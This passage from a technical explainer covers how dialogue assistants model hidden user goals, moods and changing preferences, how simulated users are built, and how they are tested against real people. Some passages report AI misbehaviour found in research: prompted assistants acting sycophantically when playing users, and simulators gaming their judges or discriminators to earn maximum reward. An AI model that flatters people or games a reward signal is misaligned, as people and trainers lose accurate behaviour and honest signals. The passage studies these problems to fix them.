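Few conversations strictly meet the separation assumption, because different types of user respond to some messages, such as "hello", in much the same way. Chen and colleagues also cover types that become distinguishable over a stretch of conversation, whichever policy the assistant follows. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) dropped the separation assumption and gave the first sample-efficient algorithm for a small, fixed number of types. The number of samples it needs still grows exponentially with the number of types, which the earlier lower bound shows is unavoidable.

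These bounds assume a learner with no prior knowledge and the most difficult users possible. A language model already knows a lot about how people talk, and few customers reveal what they want only after a particular series of questions. Those few are still a risk, because random exploration will seldom produce that series.

### A goal that moves during the conversation

The voicemail system assumed that a caller's goal stays constant while it asks questions. If there is instead a 10% chance before each answer that the goal flips from save to delete or back, the system must account for that possible change before it applies Bayes' rule. It does this by replacing *b*, its belief in save, with 0.9*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*), which pulls the belief towards one half. The starting belief of 0.65 drops to 0.62. If the recogniser then returns "save", the weights are 0.62 × 0.8 = 0.496 for save and 0.38 ×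 0.3 = 0.114 for delete, which gives a new belief in save of 0.813.

The table compares this tracker with one that assumes a constant goal. Both hear "save" five times and then "delete" five times.

| Recogniser output so far | Belief in save if goals can flip | Belief in save if goals are constant |
|---|---|---|
| five "save" | 0.936 | 0.996 |
| then one "delete" | 0.616 | 0.986 |
| then two | 0.293 | 0.953 |
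| then three | 0.126 | 0.854 |
| then four | 0.067 | 0.625 |
| then five | 0.049 | 0.323 |

The tracker that allows for goal changes switches its estimate after two contrary answers, while the constant-goal tracker switches after five. The gap widens in longer conversations. After twenty "save" answers, the constant-goal tracker would need seventeen contrary answers to switch. The other would still need two, because its belief in "save" can never rise above about 0.938, however often the caller repeats it.

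If goals do flip, the constant-goal tracker makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward. After five "save" answers and two "delete" answers, it calculates an expected reward of 4.30 for saving the message, using the rewards given earlier. The true expected reward is −5.60. But if callers never change their minds, a tracker that allows for flips can ask unnecessary questions. A single recognition error would lower its belief that the caller wants to save from 0.936 to 0.616, too low for saving to have a positive expected reward, so the system would ask again. The designer therefore needs an estimate of how often goals change, which recorded calls can provide.

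The order of the answers also helps to tell a changing caller from a noisy one. If the goal is constant, five "save" answers and two "delete" answers give a belief in "save" of 0.953 in any order. If the goal can flip, the belief is 0.293 when the two "delete" answers come last and 0.921 when they come first. If recent answers in recorded calls predict the final outcome better than early ones do, goals are probably changing.

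The *hidden-mode MDP* of Choi and colleagues generalises this example. The environment is always in one of a few modes, each of which is an MDP with its own transition and reward functions. The agent sees the state but not the mode, and the mode switches at random with fixed probabilities. Their example is a lift controller that must infer from passengers' requests whether it is in the morning rush, the evening rush or neither. In dialogue, the modes could be a patient customer and an irritated one.

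Treating each pair of mode and state as one hidden state turns any hidden-mode MDP into a POMDP, but loses useful structure. With *N* states, *M* modes and *K* actions, the hidden-mode version has N²MK + M² parameters and the general POMDP has M²N²K. The traffic-light problem in the paper has eight states, three modes and two actions, so the hidden-mode version has 393 parameters and the POMDP has 1,152. The smaller model learned faster from the same data.

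A constant chance of switching is a crude description of mood, since a user who has just become annoyed is unlikely to calm down on the next turn. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes a variant in which each mode lasts for a random duration that the designer can model separately. Hidden-mode MDPs also assume that the agent doesn't cause the switches. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) removes that restriction by giving the hidden parameter a transition function that can depend on the agent's actions. This version can describe an assistant that irritates its user, although the transition function itself stays fixed.

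### How well language models follow a shift

A language model has no explicit flip probability, so researchers test whether it behaves as if it had a sensible one. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested customer-service agents on 315 tasks in banking, retail and air travel. Simulated customers worked through a list of goals and often announced each change. An agent "recovered" from a change if it acknowledged the new goal and did not hand the customer to a human. On the new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. Claude nevertheless had a higher overall task score than GPT-4o, 69.9% against 59.5%, so acknowledging a new goal did not guarantee carrying it out.

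People also discover what they want as they go along. *ACCORD* (2026) tests this with 100 shopping and 100 travel-booking scenarios, in which GPT-5.1 plays the user. The scenarios draw on four kinds of preference, though many contain only some of them, and the simulated user has a rule for when to reveal each kind. The scores below are for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested, with a standard prompt. They are on a scale from 0 to 1 and cover the scenarios the model completed.

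| Kind of preference | When the user reveals it | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm but unstated, such as a shoe size | When the agent asks | 0.804 | 0.884 |
| Flexible | The flexibility emerges when the agent reports difficulty | 0.932 | 0.928 |
| Unachievable, such as a colour that is out of stock | The fallback emerges when the agent says the first choice is unavailable | 0.817 | 0.614 |
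| Triggered by new information | When the agent mentions the specific feature | 0.226 | 0.651 |

The score for flexible preferences is high partly because an agent that misses one still earns some credit. Triggered preferences were by far the hardest in shopping, where no model scored above 0.3. An agent cannot ask about a preference the user has not yet formed, so it has to mention a feature that might prompt one, such as the carbon-fibre plate in a running shoe. The shop has over a million products with features it might mention. Scores were better in travel, probably because each category has only about fourteen options.

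Claude satisfied every preference in 25.7% of the shopping scenarios and 21% of the travel ones. It sent the shopper an average of only 2.2 messages, although it had up to twenty turns. Prompting models to decide before each action whether to ask the user about an uncertainty barely helped the stronger ones. Llama 3.1 70B asked so many questions under this prompt that its completion rate in travel fell from 95.7% to 22.5%.

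These users change less than they appear to, because the scenario specifies in advance which feature will trigger a preference and which fallback the user will accept. The hidden state therefore includes a fixed disposition, such as "wants a carbon-fibre plate if told about one", and the environment is stationary. A policy could learn from many such conversations that mentioning features is worthwhile. Real shoppers may have no such disposition until they hear about the feature, but a trainer only needs to know how often similar shoppers respond to similar information.

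### Preferences that change over weeks

An assistant that remembers past conversations faces a slower version of the voicemail problem and has less evidence to work with, because people seldom say that a preference has lapsed. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) began *HorizonBench*, a benchmark first posted in April 2026 and revised in November, by measuring how often preferences lapse. They surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Each time, participants named an event they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect on a seven-point scale. Two weeks later, they rated the same six again.

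Of the 470 events with complete ratings, 17.5% changed preferences, which the researchers defined as two to five of the six ratings moving by at least three points. Some of this movement may be ordinary inconsistency in how people fill in a scale. Even at face value, the figure means that an assistant shouldn't discard what it knows about a user whenever something happens in their life. But if events are independent, the probability that at least one of four has changed the user's preferences is about 54%.

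The benchmark uses a similar rate, 15%, to generate six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. The tested model later has to choose which of five replies suits the user best. If the user's preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference. The benchmark has 4,245 such questions, and the conversation histories average about 163,000 tokens.

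Claude Opus 4.5 did best among the 25 models in the main test, with 52.8% correct. Ten models did worse than the 20% expected from random guessing, because the researchers kept only questions that five models, some of them also among the 25, had all answered wrongly without the history. The option that looks obvious is therefore usually wrong. With a looser filter, average accuracy was about 12 points higher, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to how often an assistant would misjudge an ordinary user.

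Comparisons within the benchmark are more informative. When models were wrong about a changed preference, they picked the outdated option 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. On average, they were 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Both effects are consistent across models but fairly small, and most of the errors would have occurred even if no preferences had changed.

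In a smaller experiment, Li, Paranjape and colleagues asked two newer models 200 questions about changed preferences. They gave the models only the conversations that expressed the old preference, those that described the life event, and any that later expressed the new preference. Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0%, compared with 28.5% with the full history, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58.0%, compared with 63.5%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised the scores by 22 and 11 points respectively, so the models could use a change much better when told about it than when they had to infer it.

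Most of the questions were answerable, since a majority of three human annotators picked the intended new value on 87% of 60 items when given the old preference and the user's messages about the event. This was an easier task than finding both in a long history. Replacing the history with the ten messages that best matched the question by keyword lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1% to 42.2%. Keyword search can miss relevant messages because, for example, a message about a promotion shares few words with a question about how to discuss philosophy.

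A model may recognise a change and still not act on it. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) asked people which replies they preferred when a remembered preference was established, uncertain or revised. For established preferences, 90.4% wanted the assistant simply to act on them. For uncertain ones, only 8.5% did, and most preferred a question, a request for confirmation or a reply that kept several options open.

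Eight language models could usually pick a suitable reply from a list, even for uncertain preferences (82.4% of the time, where chance was 50%). When they wrote their own reply to an uncertain preference, its approach was suitable only 36.9% of the time. Most often they acted on the old preference. They followed an approach on 95% of turns when told which one to take, so the weak point was choosing it. In POMDP terms, a better belief is not enough if the policy doesn't use it. Prompting did not fix the models' choice of approach, but training that rewarded the approaches people preferred did help.

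### When the population changes

A shop's customers also change as a group. A new product attracts different people, a new button lets customers correct an address without writing in, and experience with other assistants changes how people phrase requests. Sometimes only the mix of types changes, as when the voicemail system moved to another office, and the trainer just has to re-estimate how common each type is. At other times the same words come to mean something else, and the user model itself is out of date. For example, if customers used to type a few keywords and now usually write full sentences, a three-word message that was once normal may be a sign of impatience.

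The earlier example shows how old data can mislead. Suppose 95% of users once wanted short answers. Giving a short answer without asking earned an average reward of 0.95, while asking first earned 0.9, so the assistant learned not to ask. Then the company adds the assistant to a research tool, and the share of users who want short answers falls to 50%. Giving a short answer without asking now earns 0.5, while asking first still earns 0.9. If the trainer pools 90,000 old conversations with 10,000 new ones, the estimated share is 90.5%, so not asking still appears slightly better. The new conversations alone would have shown that asking is now better.

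A developer can look for such a change by fitting a user model to older conversations and testing it on recent ones. If the model predicts the recent conversations clearly worse than held-out older ones, something in the population has changed. Checking each type of user separately then helps to show whether the mix of types has changed or users within a type are behaving differently.

The remedy depends on how the user's behaviour changes. *Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization* (2020), which is about learning from logged data, distinguishes smooth change from abrupt change at unknown points. After an abrupt change, a trainer can discard all earlier data. If the change is smooth, the trainer can give recent conversations more weight than old ones. Both methods reduce the effective amount of data, which makes estimates noisier.

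Some changes in user behaviour recur. A shop's December customers may buy mostly gifts and care about delivery dates, and in January the usual customers return. The logged-data paper allows for this by letting several separate periods share one hidden state. Choi and colleagues point out that a learner that only tracks the latest conditions has to relearn old ones each time they return. A shop with records of several Decembers can treat the season as a mode and reuse what it learned, but after its first December it cannot know which changes were seasonal.

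## Building a simulated user

A program that plays the shop's customer needs a distribution over goals, so that kettle buyers and people who have moved house appear about as often as they do in reality. For each goal *g*, it needs a distribution over replies *x*, the user model P(x | h, y, g), where *h* is the conversation so far and *y* is the assistant's latest message. It also needs a rule for stopping, because real customers leave, sometimes without saying so, and a rule for changing the goal if the customer can change their mind. The main methods differ mostly in whether the replies come from probabilities set by hand, a language model with instructions, or the recorded messages of real people.

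### Bigrams and agendas

Early statistical simulators produced dialogue acts, coded messages such as "inform(area = central)", instead of sentences. A bigram model counts how often each user act follows each system act in recorded dialogues, and draws the next user act from those counts. *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) points out that this user is incoherent because it reacts only to the latest system act. In the shop, it might ask for a larger kettle and then, two turns later, correct a delivery address, since each is a common reply to the system act just before it.

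*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) gives the simulated user a goal and a simple memory. The goal consists of constraints, such as a central bar that serves beer, and requests, such as its name and phone number. The program draws a goal at random from the system's database and converts it into an *agenda*, a stack of acts still to be performed, with "bye" at the bottom. On each turn, the user performs one or more acts from the top of the stack. After the system replies, the program pushes new acts onto the stack. In the paper's example, the system answers a request for beer with "Ok, a wine bar. What pricerange?" The program pushes an answer about price and, above it, a correction, so the user first says "No, beer please!" and mentions the price on a later turn.

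The dialogue ends when only "bye" is left on the agenda. After a system act, the program may change the goal by adding, altering or dropping a constraint, with probabilities that depend on simple facts such as whether the database has no match. Developers could set all these probabilities by hand, which mattered for a new system with no recordings to learn from. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) notes that researchers often wrongly call the method rule-based, although it is probabilistic. The method doesn't model mood, so a simulated user who hears the same question five times is as patient at the end as at the start.

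Recent work has returned to the stack. Most simulators built on language models are *stateless*, meaning that for every reply the model rereads the goal and the transcript to work out what it still has to say. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, observe that these simulated users forget parts of their goal and volunteer information nobody asked for. In their system, a language model first chooses among four operations on the agenda stack (PUSH, POP, MODIFY and WAIT), and a program carries them out. The model then writes the reply from the updated stack. Small models often make mistakes when they have to perform several operations in a row, so the researchers also trained some specifically for this task.

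### The role-playing simulator

The most common method today is to prompt a general language model, which requires no further training and no data on users. In the simplest version that Suh and colleagues tested, the prompt contains the line "You are role-playing as a human USER", the user's intent, and an instruction not to be too detailed. The model then replies to whatever the assistant writes.

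When a model is prompted to play the user, its replies tend to be too orderly and predictable. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found that two prompted models conveyed 70–77% of their task in the first message, while real users conveyed 56%. Like the imagined travellers who revealed their traits unasked, these simulated users give an assistant little reason to learn to ask questions.

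Suh and colleagues tried two fixes. One takes the opening message from a real conversation and has the model write the rest, so only the first turn is realistic. The other adds a randomly chosen persona to the prompt for each conversation, such as "Be Impatient: Expect fast, to-the-point answers".

A designer who uses personas must decide how common each kind of person should be. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) instructs a language model to write a whole set of personas at once and make the set as diverse as possible, with each of several behaviours switched on or off for each persona. Diversity helps a tester find an assistant's weak points, but for training, the proportions matter too. If one in fifty real customers is hostile but one in five simulated customers is, the policy will become more cautious than most customers need.

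A prompted model also tends to overplay its persona, whereas people with little patience, for example, are not impatient in every message. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, extracted cognitive profiles from real conversations and had a language model judge how well users matched them. The real users scored 0.72 against their own profiles, while a model prompted with the same profiles scored 0.90.

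### Why a good assistant makes a poor user

Developers train assistants to give complete, well-organised answers and to accommodate the other party, but users often type as little as they can and stick to their original goal. A prompt that tells an assistant to act as a user therefore has to counteract that training on every turn.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) reports two tests of assistants prompted to play the user. In the first, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it is unsure and asks the user for the answer. A person who wanted to know the answer would be unlikely to supply it, but GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to in about 61% of cases. In the second, the assistant cannot answer the user's question and suggests another topic. For example, when it cannot say who sang a certain song, it proposes exploring unusual musical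 instruments instead. GPT-4o dropped its question and accepted the new topic about 29% of the time. The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to please whoever they are talking to. Prompted assistants also rarely ended a conversation, even when explicitly told how to.

Assistant training itself seems to be responsible, because its effects persist when the model learns from real users. Naous and colleagues trained user models from base models, which have only learned to predict text, and from assistants made from them. Starting from base models gave lower *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real users' messages. Among the assistants, starting from the larger one gave a higher perplexity than starting from the smaller one (27.25 against 18.45).

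Their summary, that better assistants make worse simulators, is slightly overstated as a general law. GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on four of six tests, but better on the other two. Among the prompted models that Gul and colleagues tested in 2026, GPT-5.6-Sol, a strong assistant, had the highest rate of conversations passing as human. That rate was only 10.2%, so greater general ability has not removed the problem.

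### Fine-tuning on real users' messages

Naous and colleagues reversed the usual training. Their model, UserLM, learns to write the user's side of WildChat, a large collection of conversations between the public and ChatGPT. For each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what the user wanted. Training then minimises

−Σ log P(x | h, y, g)

over the user's messages, where *g* is now the summary. The assistant's messages appear in the input, but the model isn't trained to produce them. After the assistant's last message, the target is a special token that ends the conversation. In one WildChat example that Suh and colleagues reproduce, someone asks for help to turn a website into a PDF, reads the instructions, writes "Can you do that for me?" and leaves after the assistant says it cannot. The simulator learns three things from this: how to open, how to follow up, and when to go. In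 all, 343,951 conversations gave just over a million such training examples.

A developer needs a summary of the user's goal to direct the simulator to a task, but if the summary contains every detail, the simulator just repeats it. Naous and colleagues therefore state the overall goal and leave out the specifics, so the simulator has to supply them.

Because of that freedom, simulators built this way typically fail by wandering from the task or leaving before they have stated all of it. Gul and colleagues found that between 19% and 51% of the messages from most fine-tuned simulators conveyed no part of the task, compared with 7% for real users. Long training can also make the replies monotonous, because the model learns the common ones well and loses the rare ones, a problem known as *mode collapse*. The simulator has also been trained only on people's replies to older assistants. Suh and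 colleagues warn that a policy in training may lead the simulator into unfamiliar conversations, where its replies become unrealistic and the policy can learn to exploit them.

A less obvious error comes from writing the summary after the conversation ends. Suppose it says the customer wanted a larger kettle but kept the original order. The customer kept it only because the old assistant could offer no delivery before Monday. A simulator given that summary will tend to keep the original order even if a new assistant finds a courier for Thursday.

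Tennenholtz and colleagues call this *look-ahead bias* and illustrate it with a shop that recommends one of two items. Shoppers buy the first item 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the second 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of the recorded conversations have the label "bought". A new assistant that always recommends the first item should sell to 80% of shoppers. But a simulator that draws its label before the conversation, at the old rate, will buy 50% of the time whatever the assistant recommends. In reinforcement learning, this would hide the improvement the trainer is looking for. UserLM's short summaries are less prone to this error than a full account would be, but the model that wrote them had also read each conversation to the end.

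### Rewards for passing as human

Fine-tuning treats the message a person sent as the only right answer, although the same person could have written many others. Several recent methods instead score a reply on whether a person could have written it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, train a simulator of particular individuals, a method they call Turing-RL. The model receives some of a person's earlier messages, a short persona that another model has inferred from them, and a conversation that breaks off where the person is about to reply. It first goes through a round of fine-tuning on real replies, each with a line of reasoning that might have led to it. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as follows:

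1. The simulator writes four candidate replies.
2. For each candidate, a judge model sees the person's history and two replies in random order, the candidate and the real one.
3. The judge gives a score *s* from 1 to 7, where 1 means that the real reply is clearly the human one and 7 means that the candidate is.
4. The reward is (min(s, 5) − 1)/6, with a penalty if the candidate is much longer or shorter than the real reply.
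5. The update favours candidates that score above the average of the four.

If the scores are 2, 4, 5 and 7, the rewards are 0.17, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.67, with an average of 0.5, so the candidates scoring 5 and 7 gain equally. Wang and colleagues introduced the cap because, in early runs, the simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than real ones. The cap may not have removed the effect completely. Human judges picked the simulator's chat replies over the real ones 57% of the time, while a perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time.

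Turing-RL trains a simulated user on single replies to real conversations, so the simulator isn't trained to stay consistent over a conversation of its own, and the developer doesn't give it a goal.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, score whole conversations. They began with a simulator fine-tuned on sessions between consenting users and Ash, a mental-health support chatbot. They then trained a second model, the *discriminator*, to tell simulated sessions from real ones. After each user message, it gives a probability *p* that the session is real. The reward for a message is the change it causes in the log-odds:

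r = log(p / (1 − p)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

Here p₀ is the probability before the message. A message that raises it from 0.50 to 0.55 scores 0.20, and one that raises it from 0.90 to 0.95 scores 0.75. The same increase of five percentage points scores higher near certainty, where it is harder to achieve.

The researchers use these rewards to choose pairs of messages for training. The simulator writes eight alternatives for each of the messages with the highest and lowest rewards. The researchers pair the best alternative with the worst, and keep the pair only if the best has a positive reward and the worst a negative one. *Direct preference optimisation* then trains the simulator to make the better message more likely relative to the worse. After each round, they train a new discriminator on the updated simulator's sessions and repeat the process. Three rounds restored most of the variety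 in phrasing that fine-tuning had removed.

A fresh discriminator matters because a simulator can learn the weaknesses of an old one. In the experiments of Gul and colleagues, a simulator trained against a fixed discriminator earned the maximum score within 75 steps by writing longer messages in fewer turns. Their own system, UserLM-2.0, retrains the discriminator every 25 steps. It also rewards staying on task, which a reward for sounding human does not guarantee. The total is

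quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulator repeats itself, copies out its instructions or slips into the assistant's role, and otherwise 1. Coverage is the share of the task's parts that the user has conveyed. Naturalness is 1 if the discriminator classifies the conversation as real, and otherwise 0. Termination adds 0.2 if the user leaves once every part has been conveyed and subtracts 0.2 if the user leaves too soon. A user who conveys all four parts of a task and leaves on time, but fails to convince the discriminator, scores 1.2. A user who convinces the discriminator but leaves after conveying only three parts scores 1.55, and one who does everything right scores 2.2.

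Gul and colleagues also tried a language model as the judge of naturalness, but the resulting simulators passed as human less often than one trained with no naturalness reward. This may not contradict the success of Turing-RL, because the two papers measure different things. Gul and colleagues used trained detectors, which can pick up statistical patterns across a whole conversation, while Wang and colleagues asked people and another language model to judge single replies. A simulator could produce convincing single replies and still be detected over a whole conversation.

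In *UserLM-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) address a different fault, that simulated users give in as soon as a sales agent pushes. Before every reply, their simulator reasons about what the agent is trying to achieve, reviews its own concerns, plans its next move, updates its state and adjusts its tone. The researchers fine-tuned it on generated conversations that included this reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with two kinds of reward. The format reward checks whether the reasoning is present and long enough and whether the required fields are filled in. The other reward is the average of rubric scores for fidelity to the profile, the quality of the reasoning, whether the reply follows from it, and strategy, which includes spotting and countering traps such as false urgency.

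None of these scores is based on comparing a reply with what a real person said. A simulator with a perfect score sees through false urgency every time, whereas salespeople use the tactic because it works on many customers. UserLM-R1 therefore gives a sales assistant demanding practice, but its rewards don't ensure that it resists such tactics only as often as real customers do.

### Mood and changes of mind

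The methods represent different parts of the user's hidden state.

| Method | Goal | Mood | Change of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Explicit constraints and requests | Absent | Constraints can change after a system act |
| Role-playing prompt | Stated in the prompt | Absent unless the prompt describes it, often as a fixed trait | Only if the developer writes one in |
| UserLM | A short summary, fixed for the conversation | Implicit in the learned replies | Implicit in the learned replies |
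| Turing-RL | Inferred from the conversation | Can appear in the reasoning, but nothing tracks it | No separate rule |
| DIAL | Implied by the user's profile and past sessions | Implicit in the learned replies | Implicit in the learned replies |
| UserLM-R1 | A list of concerns drawn up on the first turn | Levels of trust, emotion, patience and participation, updated every turn | The list stays fixed |

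An implicit mood can be realistic, since real users' messages contain real irritation. But a developer cannot set it, read it or check what changed it. With a plain persona, the mood may not change sensibly either. In pilot runs for *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), some simulated users became hostile at once and others stayed flat throughout. To fix this, the researchers used a schedule that increased the emotion as the conversation went on. This is adequate for a stress test but has a serious defect for reinforcement learning, because anger that depends on the turn number rises whatever the assistant does, and a policy cannot learn to prevent it.

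The simulated user's mood has to respond to the assistant. The prompt in *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) separates beliefs and values, which change slowly and only for good reason, from emotion and intent, which react to the current turn. The user may leave abruptly when frustration peaks. Tennenholtz and colleagues formalise the same idea. Before the conversation, the developer fixes a starting state z₀ and a profile *c*, such as "low patience", which governs how the state reacts. On each turn, the simulator draws a new state from P(z′ | h, z, c) and then a reply that depends on z′. This process avoids look-ahead bias because it doesn't use information about how the conversation ends, so a user with little patience may never get angry if the assistant is good.

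Transcripts don't record people's moods, so it is hard to find out how real moods react to a conversation. *HumanLM* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a simulator to describe a person's beliefs and emotions before it writes a reply. The training rewards descriptions that fit the real person's reply. That reply is the only evidence for the descriptions, and several moods may fit it equally well.

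Changes of goal have received less attention. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* builds conversations backwards from a task with a known answer. The user's goal changes during the conversation and ends as that task, so a program can score the result. Because the final goal is fixed before the assistant writes anything, this tests whether an assistant can follow a change of goal but not whether it can cause one, as the shop's assistant does when it reports a Monday delivery.

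### A specification for one customer

The kettle buyer could be specified like this:

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Hidden goal | Swap the small kettle in the last order for the larger one, if it arrives by Friday |
| Persona | Types short messages on a phone, skips punctuation, does not have the order number |
| Revealing information | Opens without naming the item; names the kettle when asked what to change; mentions Friday only when the assistant asks about timing or gives a delivery date |
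| Patience | Starts at 3 and drops by 1 each time the assistant repeats a question the customer has answered |
| Change of mind | If standard delivery would miss Friday, 70% of such customers keep the original order and 30% will pay for faster delivery |
| Stopping | Leaves once the order is settled, or without a word when patience reaches 0 |

The customer opens with "hi need to change something in my last order". The assistant asks what should change, and the customer writes "the kettle, want the bigger one". The assistant replies that the larger kettle is in stock and would arrive on Monday. That date triggers the customer to reveal a deadline, "no good, need it by friday". The program then samples the customer's reaction, and in this run the customer is willing to pay. If the assistant offers express delivery for £4, the customer writes "ok do that" and leaves after the confirmation.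 If the assistant only apologises, the customer writes "leave it then" and the order stays as it was.

A clumsier assistant first asks for the order number. The customer writes "dont have it". The assistant asks three more times in different words, the customer's patience falls to 0, and the customer leaves without mentioning the kettle or Friday.

An ordinary program can keep the patience count and make the random draw, much as ARGUS keeps its stack, while the language model writes the words. The program should withhold the Friday deadline from the model's prompt until the rule releases it, because prompted models tend to put too much information in the first message. The 70/30 split and the starting patience are illustrative. A shop would have to estimate them from records of how its customers reacted when a delivery was late or an assistant repeated itself.

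## Testing a simulated user against real people

Researchers check simulated users against people in four main ways, listed here from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Test | What researchers compare | What a simulator can pass and still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages | The length, tone and wording of individual messages | How often real users write such messages |
| Distributions of behaviour | How common each behaviour is across many users | Whether the assistant succeeds as often as with people |
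| Outcomes | How the same assistant fares with people and with the simulator | How users would treat a different assistant |
| A worse assistant | How users' behaviour shifts when the assistant is deliberately bad | Reactions to other changes in the assistant |

The last test matters most for reinforcement learning, because training keeps changing the assistant. A simulator can fail an early test and still do fairly well on a later one.

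### From single messages to whole populations

Simulated users' messages are often several times longer than real people's. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,856 simulated conversations with 2,124 human ones about planning trips, meals, gifts and learning. The simulated users wrote about 178 tokens per turn and the people 37. The simulated users were polite in 99.8% of conversations, compared with 4.7% for people, and gave positive feedback in 99.6%, compared with 25.1%. Most people gave no feedback. If a developer rewarded an assistant for positive feedback, almost every conversation with these simulated users would get the same score, so there would be almost no training signal.

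Prompting a simulated user to write shorter messages may correct their average length without making the conversations realistic. In *AutoSim* (2026), a language model playing a search user wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Changing the prompt shifted such averages, but a trained classifier could still tell simulated sessions from real ones. Its AUC, the probability that it rates a random real session as more likely to be real than a random simulated one, was at least 0.85 for every prompt, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When the simulator was shown examples of real users' terse messages, the AUC was 0.94, the same as with the original prompt.

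This is a form of the *classifier two-sample test*. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) explains that the researcher mixes real and generated data, trains a classifier on one part and tests it on the rest. The test covers the whole distribution, so it can detect problems that judging conversations one by one would miss. For example, each conversation might look real even if every simulated customer wanted a larger kettle and none needed one because they had moved house. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) makes the comparison easier to interpret by labelling real and simulated dialogues along eight dimensions and comparing the distributions of labels.

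Testing a simulator with a classifier can make it look worse or better than it is. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that separated human from simulated shopping conversations with 99% accuracy. Counts of words and word pairs alone gave 92%, and a difference in vocabulary may not affect how well an assistant does. When the simulated training examples came only from a prompted simulator, the classifier labelled about 96% of a fine-tuned simulator's conversations as human. A simulator may therefore pass because the classifier was not trained on examples of its particular faults.

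### Replacing the simulator in τ-bench with people

Comparing outcomes requires tasks that a program can score. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) provides 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database. A language model plays the customer, following a written instruction that the agent cannot see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts.

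The reward is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1. The first is whether the final database exactly matches the correct outcome, which here means the agent has returned the bottle and changed nothing else. The second is whether the agent's messages contain the required information, here the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. Yao and colleagues revised the instructions until they believed each task had only one correct outcome, but *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that some tasks are still unsolvable or have no single right answer after later revisions. τ-bench has since gained a telecom domain, where the user also has tools.

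In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customer. Three people attempted each of the 165 original tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers also ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent, built on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, with a highest success rate of 77.8%. Phan and colleagues report the same 63.6% with people for an agent built on GPT-5.5, so the two human figures may not be independent.

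The researchers compared behaviour along four dimensions. The table gives an example or two of the measures in each.

| Dimension | Measure | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Turns of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Communication style | Turns with a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information pattern | Identifiers, such as order numbers, per turn | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM) |
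| Clarification | Turns expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Reaction to errors | Turns that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, finished in three turns. It answered in full sentences and mentioned without being asked that it had no order number, which left the agent far less to work out.

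The measures of how users react to errors are the weakest, because they count words such as "instead" in all of a user's turns, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

### How the User-Sim Index works

Zhou, Sun and colleagues combine their results in the *User-Sim Index*, which runs from 0 to 100. For each behavioural measure, with value *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, they calculate

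200 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

A measure scores 100 when its value is the same for the simulated user and real people. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 47.6. Short turns made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns and 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 6.7. The score for each dimension is the average of the scores for its measures.

The fifth component compares the agent's success rates with people and with the simulator. The researchers sort tasks into five levels of difficulty and take the absolute difference between the two rates at each level. The *calibration error* is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of tasks at each level, and the component is 100 × (1 − calibration error). The sixth component measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings in a survey after the conversation.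 The index is the unweighted average of all six components.

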